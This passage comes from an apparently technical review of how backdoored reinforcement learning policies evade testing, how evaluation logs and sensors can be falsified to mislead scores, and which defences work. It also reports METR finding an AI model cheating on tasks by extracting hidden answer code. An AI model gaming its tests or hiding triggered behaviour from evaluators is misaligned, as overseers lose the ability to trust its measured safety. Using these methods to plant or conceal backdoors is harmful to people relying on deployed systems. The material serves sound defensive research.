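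The bound applies only to the conditions in the test. If the trigger appears in a share q of episodes in deployment, the overall failure rate is

(1 − q) p_clean + q p_trigger

A test without the trigger gives an upper bound only on p_clean, so p_trigger could still be anything from 0 to 1. If the robot crashes in 95% of episodes with the trigger and the attacker shows the trigger in one episode out of ten, the failure rate in deployment is at least 9.5%, which is 95 times the 0.1% bound on p_clean.

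This problem is milder in drug trials, where nobody deliberately holds back the harmful conditions until the trial is over. When a study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

### How long a test would have to run

If a trigger never occurs naturally, an ordinary test misses it however large N is. In Trade BTC, for example, the trigger was an extra input. Developers could run the trading agent for years and keep lowering their bound on p_clean, but that input would always be 0.

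A rare natural trigger is different. If it appears independently in one frame in a million, the probability that a test of a million frames misses it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces a million frames in just over nine hours. Testing on three million frames, or about 28 hours of video, reduces the probability of a miss to 5%, according to the rule of three.

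Real objects tend to stay in view, so frames are not independent. If the trigger still occupies one frame in a million on average but stays visible for 100 frames each time, it appears only once every 100 million frames. A test of a million frames then misses it 99% of the time.

Developers might also overlook a trigger that does appear. In Breakout, agents poisoned with TrojDRL lost a life after the trigger had stayed on screen for about 24 frames, so a single triggered frame might not affect the score.

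### Triggers that belong to the environment

The patches and extra inputs in most backdoor experiments look out of place. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) used ordinary features of the task as triggers. They define an in-distribution trigger as a pattern within the observations that the unaltered environment can produce. In Breakout, for example, it could be a particular combination of the ball's position, speed and direction.

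One experiment used a small grid world where an agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and three more lava squares form a separate line. The trigger was a T or cross formed by the line and the river. When it appeared during training, the attacker rewarded the agent only for stepping into it. After training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and stepped into the trigger in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

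An attacker can activate such a trigger by rearranging objects, without access to the agent's sensors or software, but the trigger might also turn up in a test. In a second example by Ashcraft and Karra, several agents had to surround a target, and the attacker retrained one of them to stop one step short of completing the circle. Every successful game passes through that position, so almost any test would reveal the fault. A trigger meant to go unnoticed in testing has to be possible but, as *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) puts it, "exceedingly rare".

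Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, built four environments to study this further. In Randomized LavaWorld, ten lava squares are placed at random, and the trigger is five of them in the shape of a plus sign. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. The walls have random colours, and one colour pattern makes the agent choose the wrong object. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a simulated robot car drives to a green circle and avoids a red one while blocks wander around it. Two blocks at set angles to the car make it head for the red circle. The fourth environment, LavaWorld, served as a comparison. Its trigger rescales or shifts the numbers in the observation and could not occur naturally.

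| Environment | Poisoned agents: success without trigger | Poisoned agents: attack success | Unpoisoned agents: target behaviour with trigger | Poisoned training runs that learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 98–99% | 98% | – | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 93% | 23–25% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | 100% | 100% | 2–5% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 98% | 98% | 3–4% | 99.6% |

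The last column shows how many runs in a larger set had an attack success rate of at least 95%. The high figures for Randomized LavaWorld and Colorful Memory cover only agents that Ashcraft and colleagues selected for having learned both behaviours. Unpoisoned agents probably score 23–25% because the scoring also accepts normal behaviour if the agent reaches the goal without seeing the trigger.

In Randomized LavaWorld, 622 of 741 poisoned runs passed the normal task, but only 99 learned the backdoor reliably. This low success rate offers little protection if the attacker supplies the finished policy, because the attacker can train many agents and deliver one that works. These attackers controlled training completely, altered the rewards and inserted the trigger in two of every ten parallel environments, which gave them far more influence than the attackers in the SleeperNets experiments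 had.

Ashcraft and colleagues argue that in-distribution triggers are the greater threat because an attacker can only insert other triggers between the sensor and the network. The foam cross that made a Turtlebot crash is a counterexample, since it never appeared naturally but anyone could hang it from a ceiling. For a tester, what matters is how often the trigger turns up by chance:

| Trigger | Chance of appearing in an episode | Chance that 1,000 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of meeting it |
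|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of 3 wall squares | 1 in 216 | 1% | 646 |
| Plus sign of lava | About 1 in 2,000 | About 61% | About 6,000 |
| Colours of 9 wall squares | 1 in 10,077,696 | 99.99% | 30 million |
| Colours of all 12 squares | 1 in 2.2 billion | Over 99.9999% | 6.5 billion |

Each wall square has six possible colours, so three squares can form 6³ = 216 patterns and nine can form 6⁹. The figure for the plus sign is an estimate that assumes the lava falls at random on the roughly 80 squares inside the grid's outer wall.

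Even the three-square trigger might escape attention. It would appear four or five times in 1,000 episodes and lower the success rate by about half a percentage point, which developers could mistake for ordinary error unless they examined each failure. However, a tester might not need to match the trigger exactly to set off the bad behaviour. Ashcraft and colleagues found that poisoned agents often chose the wrong object when the wall colours only resembled the trigger, although further training reduced this.

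### When the test also measures safety

A high score doesn't show that an agent behaved safely, so some developers measure safety separately. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost, such as a point for each step in a hazardous area, as well as a reward. It has to maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit κ:

maximise V_r^π, subject to V_c^π ≤ κ

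In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in agents of this kind. Three simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazards, with κ set to 25. Five vases stood at random positions, and the trigger was an arrangement with one vase in the centre and the other four around it.

The attacker first trains a reckless policy for reward alone and a safe policy that respects the limit. A third, backdoored policy then learns to imitate the reckless one when the vases are in the trigger arrangement and the safe one otherwise. It also learns to avoid the actions of whichever policy it isn't imitating. The attacker must control training but doesn't have to falsify any rewards.

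The following average costs are for policies based on RCPO, one of three safe learning methods in the study, with a triggered episode after roughly every ten normal ones in training:

| Robot | Unpoisoned, random vases | Unpoisoned, trigger arrangement | Poisoned, random vases | Poisoned, trigger arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20.06 | 20.08 | 16.28 | 41.89 |
| Point | 26.19 | 26.31 | 22.57 | 45.89 |
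| Ant | 20.35 | 22.01 | 19.66 | 27.76 |

The unpoisoned policies show that the arrangement isn't much more dangerous in itself. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy's cost stayed below 25 in 44 of the 45 combinations of robot, learning method and trigger frequency, but with the trigger it rose above 25 in 41 of them.

The scores without the trigger therefore give no warning, and could even mislead developers choosing between policies. At this trigger frequency, the poisoned policy had a lower cost than its unpoisoned counterpart in all nine comparisons, so a developer choosing the one that looked safer would have picked the poisoned policy every time. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Guo and colleagues suggest that training the policy to avoid reckless actions may have made it more cautious in normal conditions.

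The test also can't establish the normal cost precisely. The poisoned Point policy's cost averaged 22.57 over 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 25.01, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 27. Because costs vary so much between episodes, a single triggered episode with a cost of 46 would not stand out in a log. Its reward wouldn't cause concern either, because the average reward rose from 15.86 to 21.68 when the trigger was present.

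Longer random testing would hardly help. If each vase had a 1% chance of landing close enough to any given one of the five places, all five would be filled in about 1 episode in 83 million.

### Searching for failures

Developers can instead look for the situations in which a policy is most likely to fail. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early DeepMind study of this approach, describes a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the humanoid was trained on.

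A second network predicted how likely the agent was to fail from a given starting condition. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from failures recorded earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. To search for a failure, the program drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

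For the humanoid, the search typically took 33 episodes and cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it took 5 episodes. The typical reductions were 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for driving.

A search that concentrates on difficult conditions exaggerates the failure rate, so Uesato and colleagues correct for this with weights:

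estimated failure rate = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × C

Here p(x) is the normal probability of starting condition x, q(x) is its probability in the search, and C is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Estimating the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

This method works well for accidental failures, but a backdoor violates its assumptions. It draws only starting conditions that can occur normally, so it would never include the foam cross. Even if a tester added the cross by hand, p(x) would be 0 and the crash would add nothing to the estimate. The estimate would correctly reflect how often the robot crashes by chance, but it would miss crashes caused by an attacker who places the cross deliberately.

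The prediction network also relies on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the finished agent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. An honest agent early in training may walk into lava anywhere, but it has no reason to do so more often at a plus sign. Someone who downloads a finished policy may also have no training records.

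### What the search has to vary

A search can find a trigger only if it can produce that trigger. To produce the plus sign of lava or the vases, it has to move several objects at once. To produce the foam cross, it has to add an object that the normal task doesn't contain. If the trigger is an opponent's behaviour, as in BackdooRL, the search has to control the opponent, possibly over several steps. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) illustrates such a trigger with a sequence of four actions. An opponent with six possible actions could produce 1,296 of these sequences, but one with continuously moving joints could produce infinitely many.

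A search that only moves objects and opponents can miss a trigger that depends on a false sensor reading. In an example from *Angel or Demon* (2026), the attacker makes a walking robot's motion sensor report that the robot's body is rotating at maximum speed when it isn't. To reproduce this, the search has to change the observation without changing the robot's true state.

A test that changes one reading at a time could still miss a trigger that depends on a combination of readings. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on offline reinforcement learning in which one reading takes a high but normal value while the readings that usually change with it stay the same. Each value would pass a range check because only the combination is unusual.

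Even a test that can produce the trigger may not find it. A search that could switch the extra input in Trade BTC would need only one attempt, but one that tried the colours of nine wall squares at random would have ten million possible patterns to search. Developers can improve on random search only if partial matches make the agent behave slightly worse, or if they have access to the policy's weights and can try to reconstruct the trigger from the network.

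## How can a test be made to report a false score?

Software calculates a test score from recorded sensor measurements. If someone falsifies those records, a policy that crashes repeatedly can get a high score, even when the test includes the conditions that make it fail. A test with accurate records can also miss a dangerous policy if it lacks the conditions that make that policy fail.

### From the road to the release decision

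Suppose developers test a policy on the road from the earlier one-step example. The road is blocked, but the car goes and hits the obstruction. A camera supplies the agent's observation, and a separate collision sensor should register the impact. A computer logs both readings, an estimator turns the log into an average return, and the developers release the policy if its score is high enough. False data can enter at four points:

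| Point of entry | Effect on the car | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's camera | It acts on a false reading | The score describes the policy's behaviour with false readings |
| The collision sensor | None | The score leaves out real crashes or includes imaginary ones |
| The log | None | The score comes from records that someone has edited |
| The estimator | None | The score is wrong although the log is accurate |

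Interfering with the camera, collision sensor or log is a sensing attack, whereas changing the estimator's code is ordinary software tampering.

In this example, going earns +1 on a clear road and −10 on a blocked one, and braking earns 0. Suppose the scoring program awards +1 for every drive that ends without a signal from the collision sensor. If an attacker silences that sensor, a policy that always goes gets +1 for each crash:

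true return = ½(+1) + ½(−10) = −4.5

reported score = ½(+1) + ½(+1) = 1.0

The same calculation for the other possible rules, with an honest camera, gives:

| Policy | True return | Score with a silent collision sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always brake | 0 | 0 |
| Always go | −4.5 | 1.0 |
| Inverted rule | −5 | 0.5 |

Developers who choose the policy with the highest score would release the one that always goes. They also couldn't distinguish the correct rule from the inverted one, which drives into every obstruction.

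A sensor that misses only some crashes distorts the average score less. If it misses a share m of them, the policy that always goes scores 5.5m − 4.5, which exceeds the correct rule's 0.5 only when m is above 10/11. The penalty for each recorded crash is so large that a few are enough to pull the average down.

A test that counts failures is easier to distort. With an accurate sensor, 3,000 episodes without a crash show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most about 0.1%. If the sensor detects only a share d of crashes, the limit rises to about 0.1%/d. If it detects one crash in ten, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. If it detects none, the record sets no limit on the crash rate.

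An attacker can also lower a score. If the collision sensor reports an impact on every drive, the correct rule scores −5, and the developers may keep using an older, worse policy.

The best experimental evidence for the false evaluations that Huang and colleagues warned about comes from testing a new policy without running it.

### Scoring a policy from another policy's data

Running an untried policy can be unethical or expensive, for example if it chooses treatments for patients. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the policy's return from data collected under a different policy, such as the decisions doctors have already made. The policy that produced the data is the behaviour policy, π_b, and the policy under test is the evaluation policy, π.

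Suppose a cautious driver has produced a log of 100 episodes. The driver went on 90% of clear roads and 10% of blocked ones, and the developers want to know how a policy that always goes would have done. Importance sampling answers this by giving each record a weight:

weight = π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

Actions that the evaluation policy would take more often than the driver did count for more, and actions it would never take count for nothing:

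| Recorded state and action | Number of records | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, went | 45 | +1 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 |
| Clear, braked | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked, went | 5 | −10 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Blocked, braked | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted rewards add up to 50 − 500 = −450. Dividing by 100 episodes gives −4.5, the correct answer, although the driver took only five of the 50 blocked roads.

Now suppose someone edits the five crash records so that the road appears clear, and leaves the actions and rewards alone. Developers often have to estimate the driver's habits from the same log. It now shows 55 clear roads, on 50 of which the driver went, so every record of going has a weight of 1.1. The estimate becomes

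(45 × 1.1 × 1 + 5 × 1.1 × (−10)) / 100 = −0.055

Falsifying the state in five of the 100 records has removed almost 99% of the estimated loss. The log still contains all five crashes with their true rewards, but each crash now counts about a ninth as much as it should.

In tasks with many steps, the weights for successive actions multiply, so small errors in the estimated probabilities can grow very large. Researchers have developed several variants to control this. Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point:

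PDIS estimate = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t ρ_{i,t} r_{i,t}

Here N is the number of episodes, and ρ_{i,t} is the product of the weights in episode i up to step t. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) multiplies each episode's return by its total weight, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the weights. The result is a weighted average of the logged returns, so it can't lie outside their range. A third variant, CPDIS, divides by the sum of the weights separately at each time step. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't solve the problem in the road example, where WIS gives −0.1 after the edit.

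Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) uses no weights of this kind. It fits an action-value function to the log by making the following difference as small as possible, on average, after squaring:

Q(s, a) − [r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))]

The estimated score is the average of the fitted values at the starting states. Each value depends on the next one, so an error in a late state's value spreads back to the start of the episode.

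Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. For a single decision, the estimate is

V(s) + weight × [r − Q(s, a)]

where V(s) is the fitted value of following the evaluation policy from s. The fitted values provide a first guess, and the weighted records correct it wherever the actual reward differed from the prediction. The name comes from the fact that the method can give the right answer if either the fitted values or the weights are right. A false state can corrupt both.

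### How DOPE chooses the records to falsify

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, tested how far a limited number of false records could move these estimates. Their attack, DOPE, can target recorded states or rewards, but they changed only the states in their experiments.

The attacker has white-box knowledge of the complete dataset, the evaluation policy, the discount factor and the methods the developers use to fit their estimates. Lobo and colleagues consider this realistic in healthcare, where developers often publish models so that others can check them. The attacker also needs write access to the log or must have falsified the readings when they were taken, because publication doesn't let an outsider edit the data. With sensor access alone, an attacker would have to choose each false reading before knowing what the rest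 of the log would contain.

Lobo and colleagues express the attack as an optimisation problem. X is the matrix of recorded states, Δ contains the changes, δ_i is the change to record i, and v is the estimated score:

maximise v(θ_Δ, X + Δ) − v(θ_0, X)

subject to:

- θ_Δ minimises the fitting error L(θ, X + Δ)
- no δ_i is larger than ε
- at most a share α of the n records is changed

The parameters θ_0 are those the developers would have fitted to the true data. To lower the score, the attacker reverses the sign of the objective. The problem is bilevel because one optimisation contains another. The attacker looks for the most damaging changes, and the developers fit different parameters for each candidate set.

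An exact solution is out of reach. Choosing 50 records out of 1,000 already allows about 10^85 combinations, and the attacker would have to refit the estimator for each. DOPE relies on influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a result would change if a single data point moved slightly. The influence of record i is

I_i = ∂v/∂x_i + (∂v/∂θ)(∂θ/∂x_i)

The first term is the direct effect of the recorded state on the score. The second is its indirect effect through the fitted parameters, which the attacker can approximate from the curvature of the fitting error without refitting anything. For small changes, the total effect on the score is then roughly a sum:

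change in score ≈ Σ I_i · δ_i

With this approximation, the attacker ranks the records by influence, selects the top fraction α and moves each in the direction that shifts the score most. In the road log, the five crashes would rank high because each has a weight of 10. The approximation finds a damaging set of changes but not necessarily the worst, so the measured errors are lower limits on the errors an attacker with the same budget could cause.

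### What happened to the estimates

The five test domains were all simulated:

| Domain | What the policy does | Numbers in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Decides at each step whether to give chemotherapy | 4 |
| HIV | Chooses among four treatments | 6 |
| Mountain Car | Drives a car out of a valley | 2 |
| Cartpole | Balances a pole on a moving cart | 2 |
| Continuous Gridworld | Moves a point towards a distant corner | 2 |

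In each domain, Lobo and colleagues trained the evaluation policy with a deep Q-network. They generated the logs with the same policy, except that it acted at random 10% of the time in the HIV domain and 5% of the time in the other domains. The HIV log contained 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, so 5% of that log is 2,500 records.

They report that corrupting 3–5% of the observed states produced errors of more than 340% in HIV and 100% in Mountain Car. The full results, as 95% confidence intervals over ten runs, vary a great deal between estimators. WDR is a weighted version of the doubly robust method:

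| Domain | BRM | WDR | PDIS | CPDIS | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0% | 3.4–3.7% | 9.0–10.7% | 0.5–0.6% | 0.7% |
| HIV | 343–441% | 140–893% | 1.4–2.4% | 0.1–0.2% | 0–0.1% |
| Gridworld | 95–98% | 26–27% | 97–98% | 0% | 0% |
| Cartpole | 0% | 0% | 4–41 billion % | 0% | 0.02–0.05% |
| Mountain Car | 0.05–0.07% | 0.02–0.03% | 98–99.6% | 47–99% | 100% |

The caption to these results gives α as 1.0, which would mean the attacker could change every record. This is probably a mistake, at least for HIV, because a separate HIV test with 5% of records changed gave an error of 334% for BRM.

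WIS and CPDIS were the most robust in four of the five domains. Lobo and colleagues suggest that dividing by the weights makes any single record matter less, particularly when rewards are spread evenly over an episode. It also helps that WIS estimates can't leave the range of the logged returns, a limit that PDIS lacks. Lobo and colleagues kept the estimated probabilities at or above 0.01, but three steps at that minimum still multiply a weight by a million, which explains how the Cartpole estimates could be wrong by billions of per cent.

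The pattern reverses in Mountain Car, where WIS had the 100% error in the headline result and the BRM and WDR estimates barely changed. Lobo and colleagues don't explain the difference, so their results don't support a general rule about which estimator to trust.

The HIV result is also less alarming for safety than it looks. The attack lowered the score of a nearly optimal policy, so it would probably lead people to reject a good treatment. Lobo and colleagues also lowered the score in Gridworld. They raised it in Cancer, where the largest error was about 10%. An error of that size might decide a close comparison, but it would not make a terrible policy look excellent. Mountain Car gives better evidence that an attacker can greatly inflate a score.

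The changes to individual records were not always small. The budget ε was half the typical distance between two states in the log, and the attack uses all of it on one reading per record. If the six HIV readings were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the attacker could move one of them by about 3.5 standard deviations. In Cartpole and Mountain Car, the estimators used features taken from inside a neural network instead of the raw readings, so an attacker with access only to the sensors might not be able to produce the required changes.

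Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to cause errors like these. But in HIV and Cancer, an attacker who picked records at random and moved each in the most damaging direction did nearly as well as DOPE, so the direction of the changes mattered more there than the choice of records.

Logs with more random actions made some estimators easier to attack. When the HIV behaviour policy acted at random 25% of the time instead of 5%, the error rose from 334% to 427% for BRM and from 118% to 1,489% for WDR. This is a problem for developers, because they need some variety in a log to estimate how a different policy would perform.

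### When could a tester notice?

A tester can notice false data only when it conflicts with something the tester already knows. If the collision sensor never reports a crash and the policy always goes, half the log shows a car driving at a blocked road without a collision. Anyone who compares the camera and collision records would notice the contradiction. The attacker could remove it by changing every "blocked" to "clear" in the log, but then the test would appear to contain no blocked roads. A tester who knows that half of all roads are blocked could notice this too, because the probability of 20 clear roads in a row is about one in a million.

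The score is calculated from the log, so an attack that changes the expected score must also change the log's statistical distribution. In principle, the tester could detect this change by comparing the log with an honest log of the same policy. But the tester has no honest log of a new policy, since the test was meant to produce one. The tester can only check the log against other knowledge, such as the laws of physics, the usual mix of conditions and the highest possible score.

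A simple check would catch some of the DOPE results. In Cartpole, an estimate wrong by billions of per cent is far outside the range of returns the task could produce. A 10% error in Cancer is much harder to notice.

Lobo and colleagues also tried two standard programs that look for unusual records. These are the results for attacks on WDR, with 5% of the records changed:

| Domain | Isolation Forest: altered records flagged | Isolation Forest: honest records flagged | Local Outlier Factor: altered records flagged | Local Outlier Factor: honest records flagged |
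|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 100% | 26% | 2% | 5% |
| HIV | 47% | 16% | 8% | 7% |
| Gridworld | 100% | 90% | 1% | 7% |

Local Outlier Factor was no use for finding altered records, because it flagged them about as often as unaltered ones in HIV and less often than unaltered ones in the other two domains. Isolation Forest found every altered record in Cancer, but only about one in six of the records it flagged had been altered. A tester could not simply delete every flagged record, because this would discard about 30% of the data and might distort the score in another way.

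Comparing estimators might be more revealing, since in HIV the attack on BRM caused a huge error while the attack on WIS caused almost none. But Lobo and colleagues designed separate changes to the data for each estimator and did not report how the other estimators scored the same altered data. An attacker who expected the comparison could also try to move several estimates together.

### False observations that look normal

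*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) examines how closely false observations can match true ones while still doing harm. Its experiments target trained agents in use, with fixed policies, so they do not directly test an evaluation before release. They do show that a monitor may reveal little if it relies on the same falsified observations as the agent.

They measure how detectable an attack is with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

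KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Each x is a complete sequence of observations and actions. P gives the probability of each sequence without the attack, and Q gives its probability with the attack. The attacker tries to minimize the agent's return while keeping this divergence below a chosen limit. If the divergence is zero, P and Q are identical, and no detector that uses only the observations and actions can do better than guessing.

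The simplest example has a single decision and two possible states, A and B, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's return from 1 to 0, but the agent then observes A two thirds of the time, twice as often as it should. The attacker can instead report B whenever the state is A, and report A in half of the cases where the state is B. The agent then observes A one third of the time, as usual, and its return is 1/6. This attack does slightly less damage but is statistically undetectable.

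The road is equally likely to be clear or blocked, so an attacker can swap every reading without changing the proportion of each. A car with the correct rule would drive ahead on half the roads and brake on the other half, as it normally does, but it would hit every obstruction.

In longer tasks, the false observations must also respond believably to the agent's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their attacker knowledge of the task's dynamics so that it could show the agent a consistent but imaginary episode while the real one went differently.

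They compared these attacks with an earlier type, which changes each observation in the most damaging way within a size limit and ignores whether the sequence as a whole is plausible. The detector learned from normal episodes and had a false alarm rate of about 3%. Each cell gives the agent's average reward, followed by the share of episodes that the detector flagged:

| Task | No attack | Earlier attack | Attack with limited divergence | Attack designed for zero divergence |
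|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3.2% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 / 2.8% | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

In CartPole, the agent lost almost all its reward while the detector flagged about as many episodes as usual. The attack designed for zero divergence was much weaker in Hopper, where the agent kept about 70% of its normal reward. That attack also assumes that the attacker can replace the observations without restriction, which someone with access to only one of several sensors could not do.

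Ten university students also watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and marked those that seemed different from normal operation. They marked 34% of the normal videos, 32% of those with an illusory attack and 81% of those with the earlier attack. The first two figures are similar, which suggests that people found the illusory attack hard to spot. With only ten participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and some CartPole clips, at ten frames each, may have been too short to judge.

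The effect of such an attack on a test score would depend on what the reward was calculated from. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent's reward depends on its own history of observations and actions, so the reward provides no independent sign of the attack. A CartPole test that calculated its score this way would report close to 500 while the real pole kept falling. The score would misstate what happened in the test, but it would be a fairly accurate estimate of how the policy would perform without the attack. An evaluator who measured the pole independently would notice the difference at once.

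Such an attack therefore cannot by itself make a policy look better than it is with untampered sensors. It is more dangerous when the same interference continues after release, because the developers' monitoring could keep showing normal operation.

### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, used a simpler version of this idea against human operators. In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded that the software was meant to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the operators.

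*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how an early version of Stuxnet did this, based on its code and the design of the plant. The software took control of the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the real pressure rise. The control-room screens showed normal operation, and the automatic alarms received the same false readings. The plant's own control program kept running, but it also received the recorded readings, and its commands no longer had any effect.

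McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues also found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the early version attacked the plant by closing valves. Langner says the replay is commonly misattributed to the later, better-known version, which changed the speed of the centrifuges. That version simply suspended the normal control program, so any display that read speeds from the controller would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. Since the speed is normally constant, a frozen number would have looked right.

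Both methods hid the attack only from people who relied on the controller's data. Langner points out that if staff in the centrifuge hall had taken off their ear protection, they could have heard 164 machines slow from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and speed up again. The loop is also weaker than an illusory attack because it repeats the same small fluctuations every 21 seconds and can't respond to anything the operators do.

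Stuxnet is good evidence that attackers have built software to show operators false readings while equipment misbehaves. It is weaker evidence of the damage this can do because, as Langner notes, outsiders don't know how many controllers were infected, and the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had other causes. The attack didn't involve a learning agent or a policy test, but a test bench that takes its scores from a compromised controller would have the same weakness.

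### When the tested agent distorts its own score

A score can also be false without an outside attacker, if the agent being tested exploits the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures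 a robust measurement. The two lower estimates also depend on detecting the cheating, because undetected cheating would count as an ordinary success.

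## Can a finished policy be checked or repaired?

Many developers download or buy a trained policy and have no control over how its supplier trained it. Even if its test score is misleading, they can examine the policy. They can clean each observation before the policy receives it, search for inputs that make the policy misbehave, inspect its network's activity, or watch for unusual actions while it is in use. Each approach relies on something the developers already trust, usually observations that no attacker has altered.

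### Removing the trigger from the observation

A white patch in the corner of a game screen stands out because the pixels there never change in normal play. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues use this fact in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method sanitises the observations and leaves the policy alone:

1. Run the policy in an environment without an attacker and record a large number of observations.
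2. Calculate their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in an observation vary together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the matrix also gives the amount of variation along each.
3. Keep the d directions with the most variation. They span the safe subspace, E. The other directions form its complement, E⊥.
4. In deployment, project every observation onto E, which deletes any part of it that lies in E⊥.

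Let P be the projection, s the true observation and t the change that the trigger makes to it. If t lies entirely in E⊥, then Pt = 0 and

P(s + t) = Ps + Pt = Ps

The policy therefore receives the same input with the trigger as without it. The projection may also delete some real information, but the effect is limited if the policy is smooth. For a policy whose output never changes by more than L times the change in its input,

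‖π(Ps) − π(s)‖ ≤ L‖Ps − s‖

The right-hand side is small if clean observations hardly extend into E⊥. With enough clean observations to estimate E accurately, the sanitised policy's return when the trigger is present is close to its normal return. Developers don't need to know the trigger or have access to the policy's weights.

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) formally states the two conditions the guarantee depends on. Normal observations must stay within fixed bounds along the directions in E⊥, and the attacker must be able to insert triggers only in E⊥. The attacker has no reason to respect the second condition.

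A linear projection onto the safe subspace can remove unusual directions from an observation, but not unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose a car observes its distance from a lorry, its speed and one pixel that is always 0 in clean data, so the safe subspace covers only distance and speed. If the trigger sets the pixel to 1, the projection turns (30, 20, 1) back into (30, 20, 0). But if the trigger is a distance of exactly 30 at a speed of exactly 20, the projection leaves it unchanged, because both numbers vary in normal driving.

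*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tested this weakness in Breakout. The trigger was a tile missing from a position where the game would not normally leave a gap. Sanitisation neutralised a 3-by-3-pixel white square, but it did not improve the agent's play when the trigger was the missing tile, however many clean frames the researchers used. Tiles disappear in every normal game, so the safe subspace has to include changes of that kind. Sanitisation also took several days, longer than training the agent.

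The method works well against a patch that meets the condition. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) tested it on a poisoned Pong agent, ending each game after the first point so that scores ranged from −1 to 1. With the patch present, sanitisation raised the average score from 0.03 to 0.97.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies a related method to software that manages mobile networks, and reports 100% recovery with either 2,048 clean states or only eight. Eight states can span at most eight directions, so the result suggests that normal readings in that task vary in very few independent ways, whereas a camera image varies in thousands. The paper also assumes that the trigger lies within E⊥, so the 100% doesn't apply to an attacker who uses ordinary readings.

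### Searching for an opponent's trigger moves

Projection helps little when the trigger is an opponent's behaviour, as in BackdooRL, because opponents move in normal games too. *PolicyCleanse* instead trains a new opponent to find the moves that make the suspect policy fail. The suspect policy stays fixed while the opponent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the negative of the suspect policy's reward as its own.

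In each attempt, the opponent acts for 10 steps against simulated humanoids or 40 steps against four-legged "ants". It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's rewards. The wait is necessary because a poisoned agent's total reward becomes clearly abnormal only after about 40 steps.

For humanoids, the program counts a fall as a sign of a backdoor. For ants, it compares the reversed reward with 500 results against an idle opponent and raises an alarm if the reward exceeds

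median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

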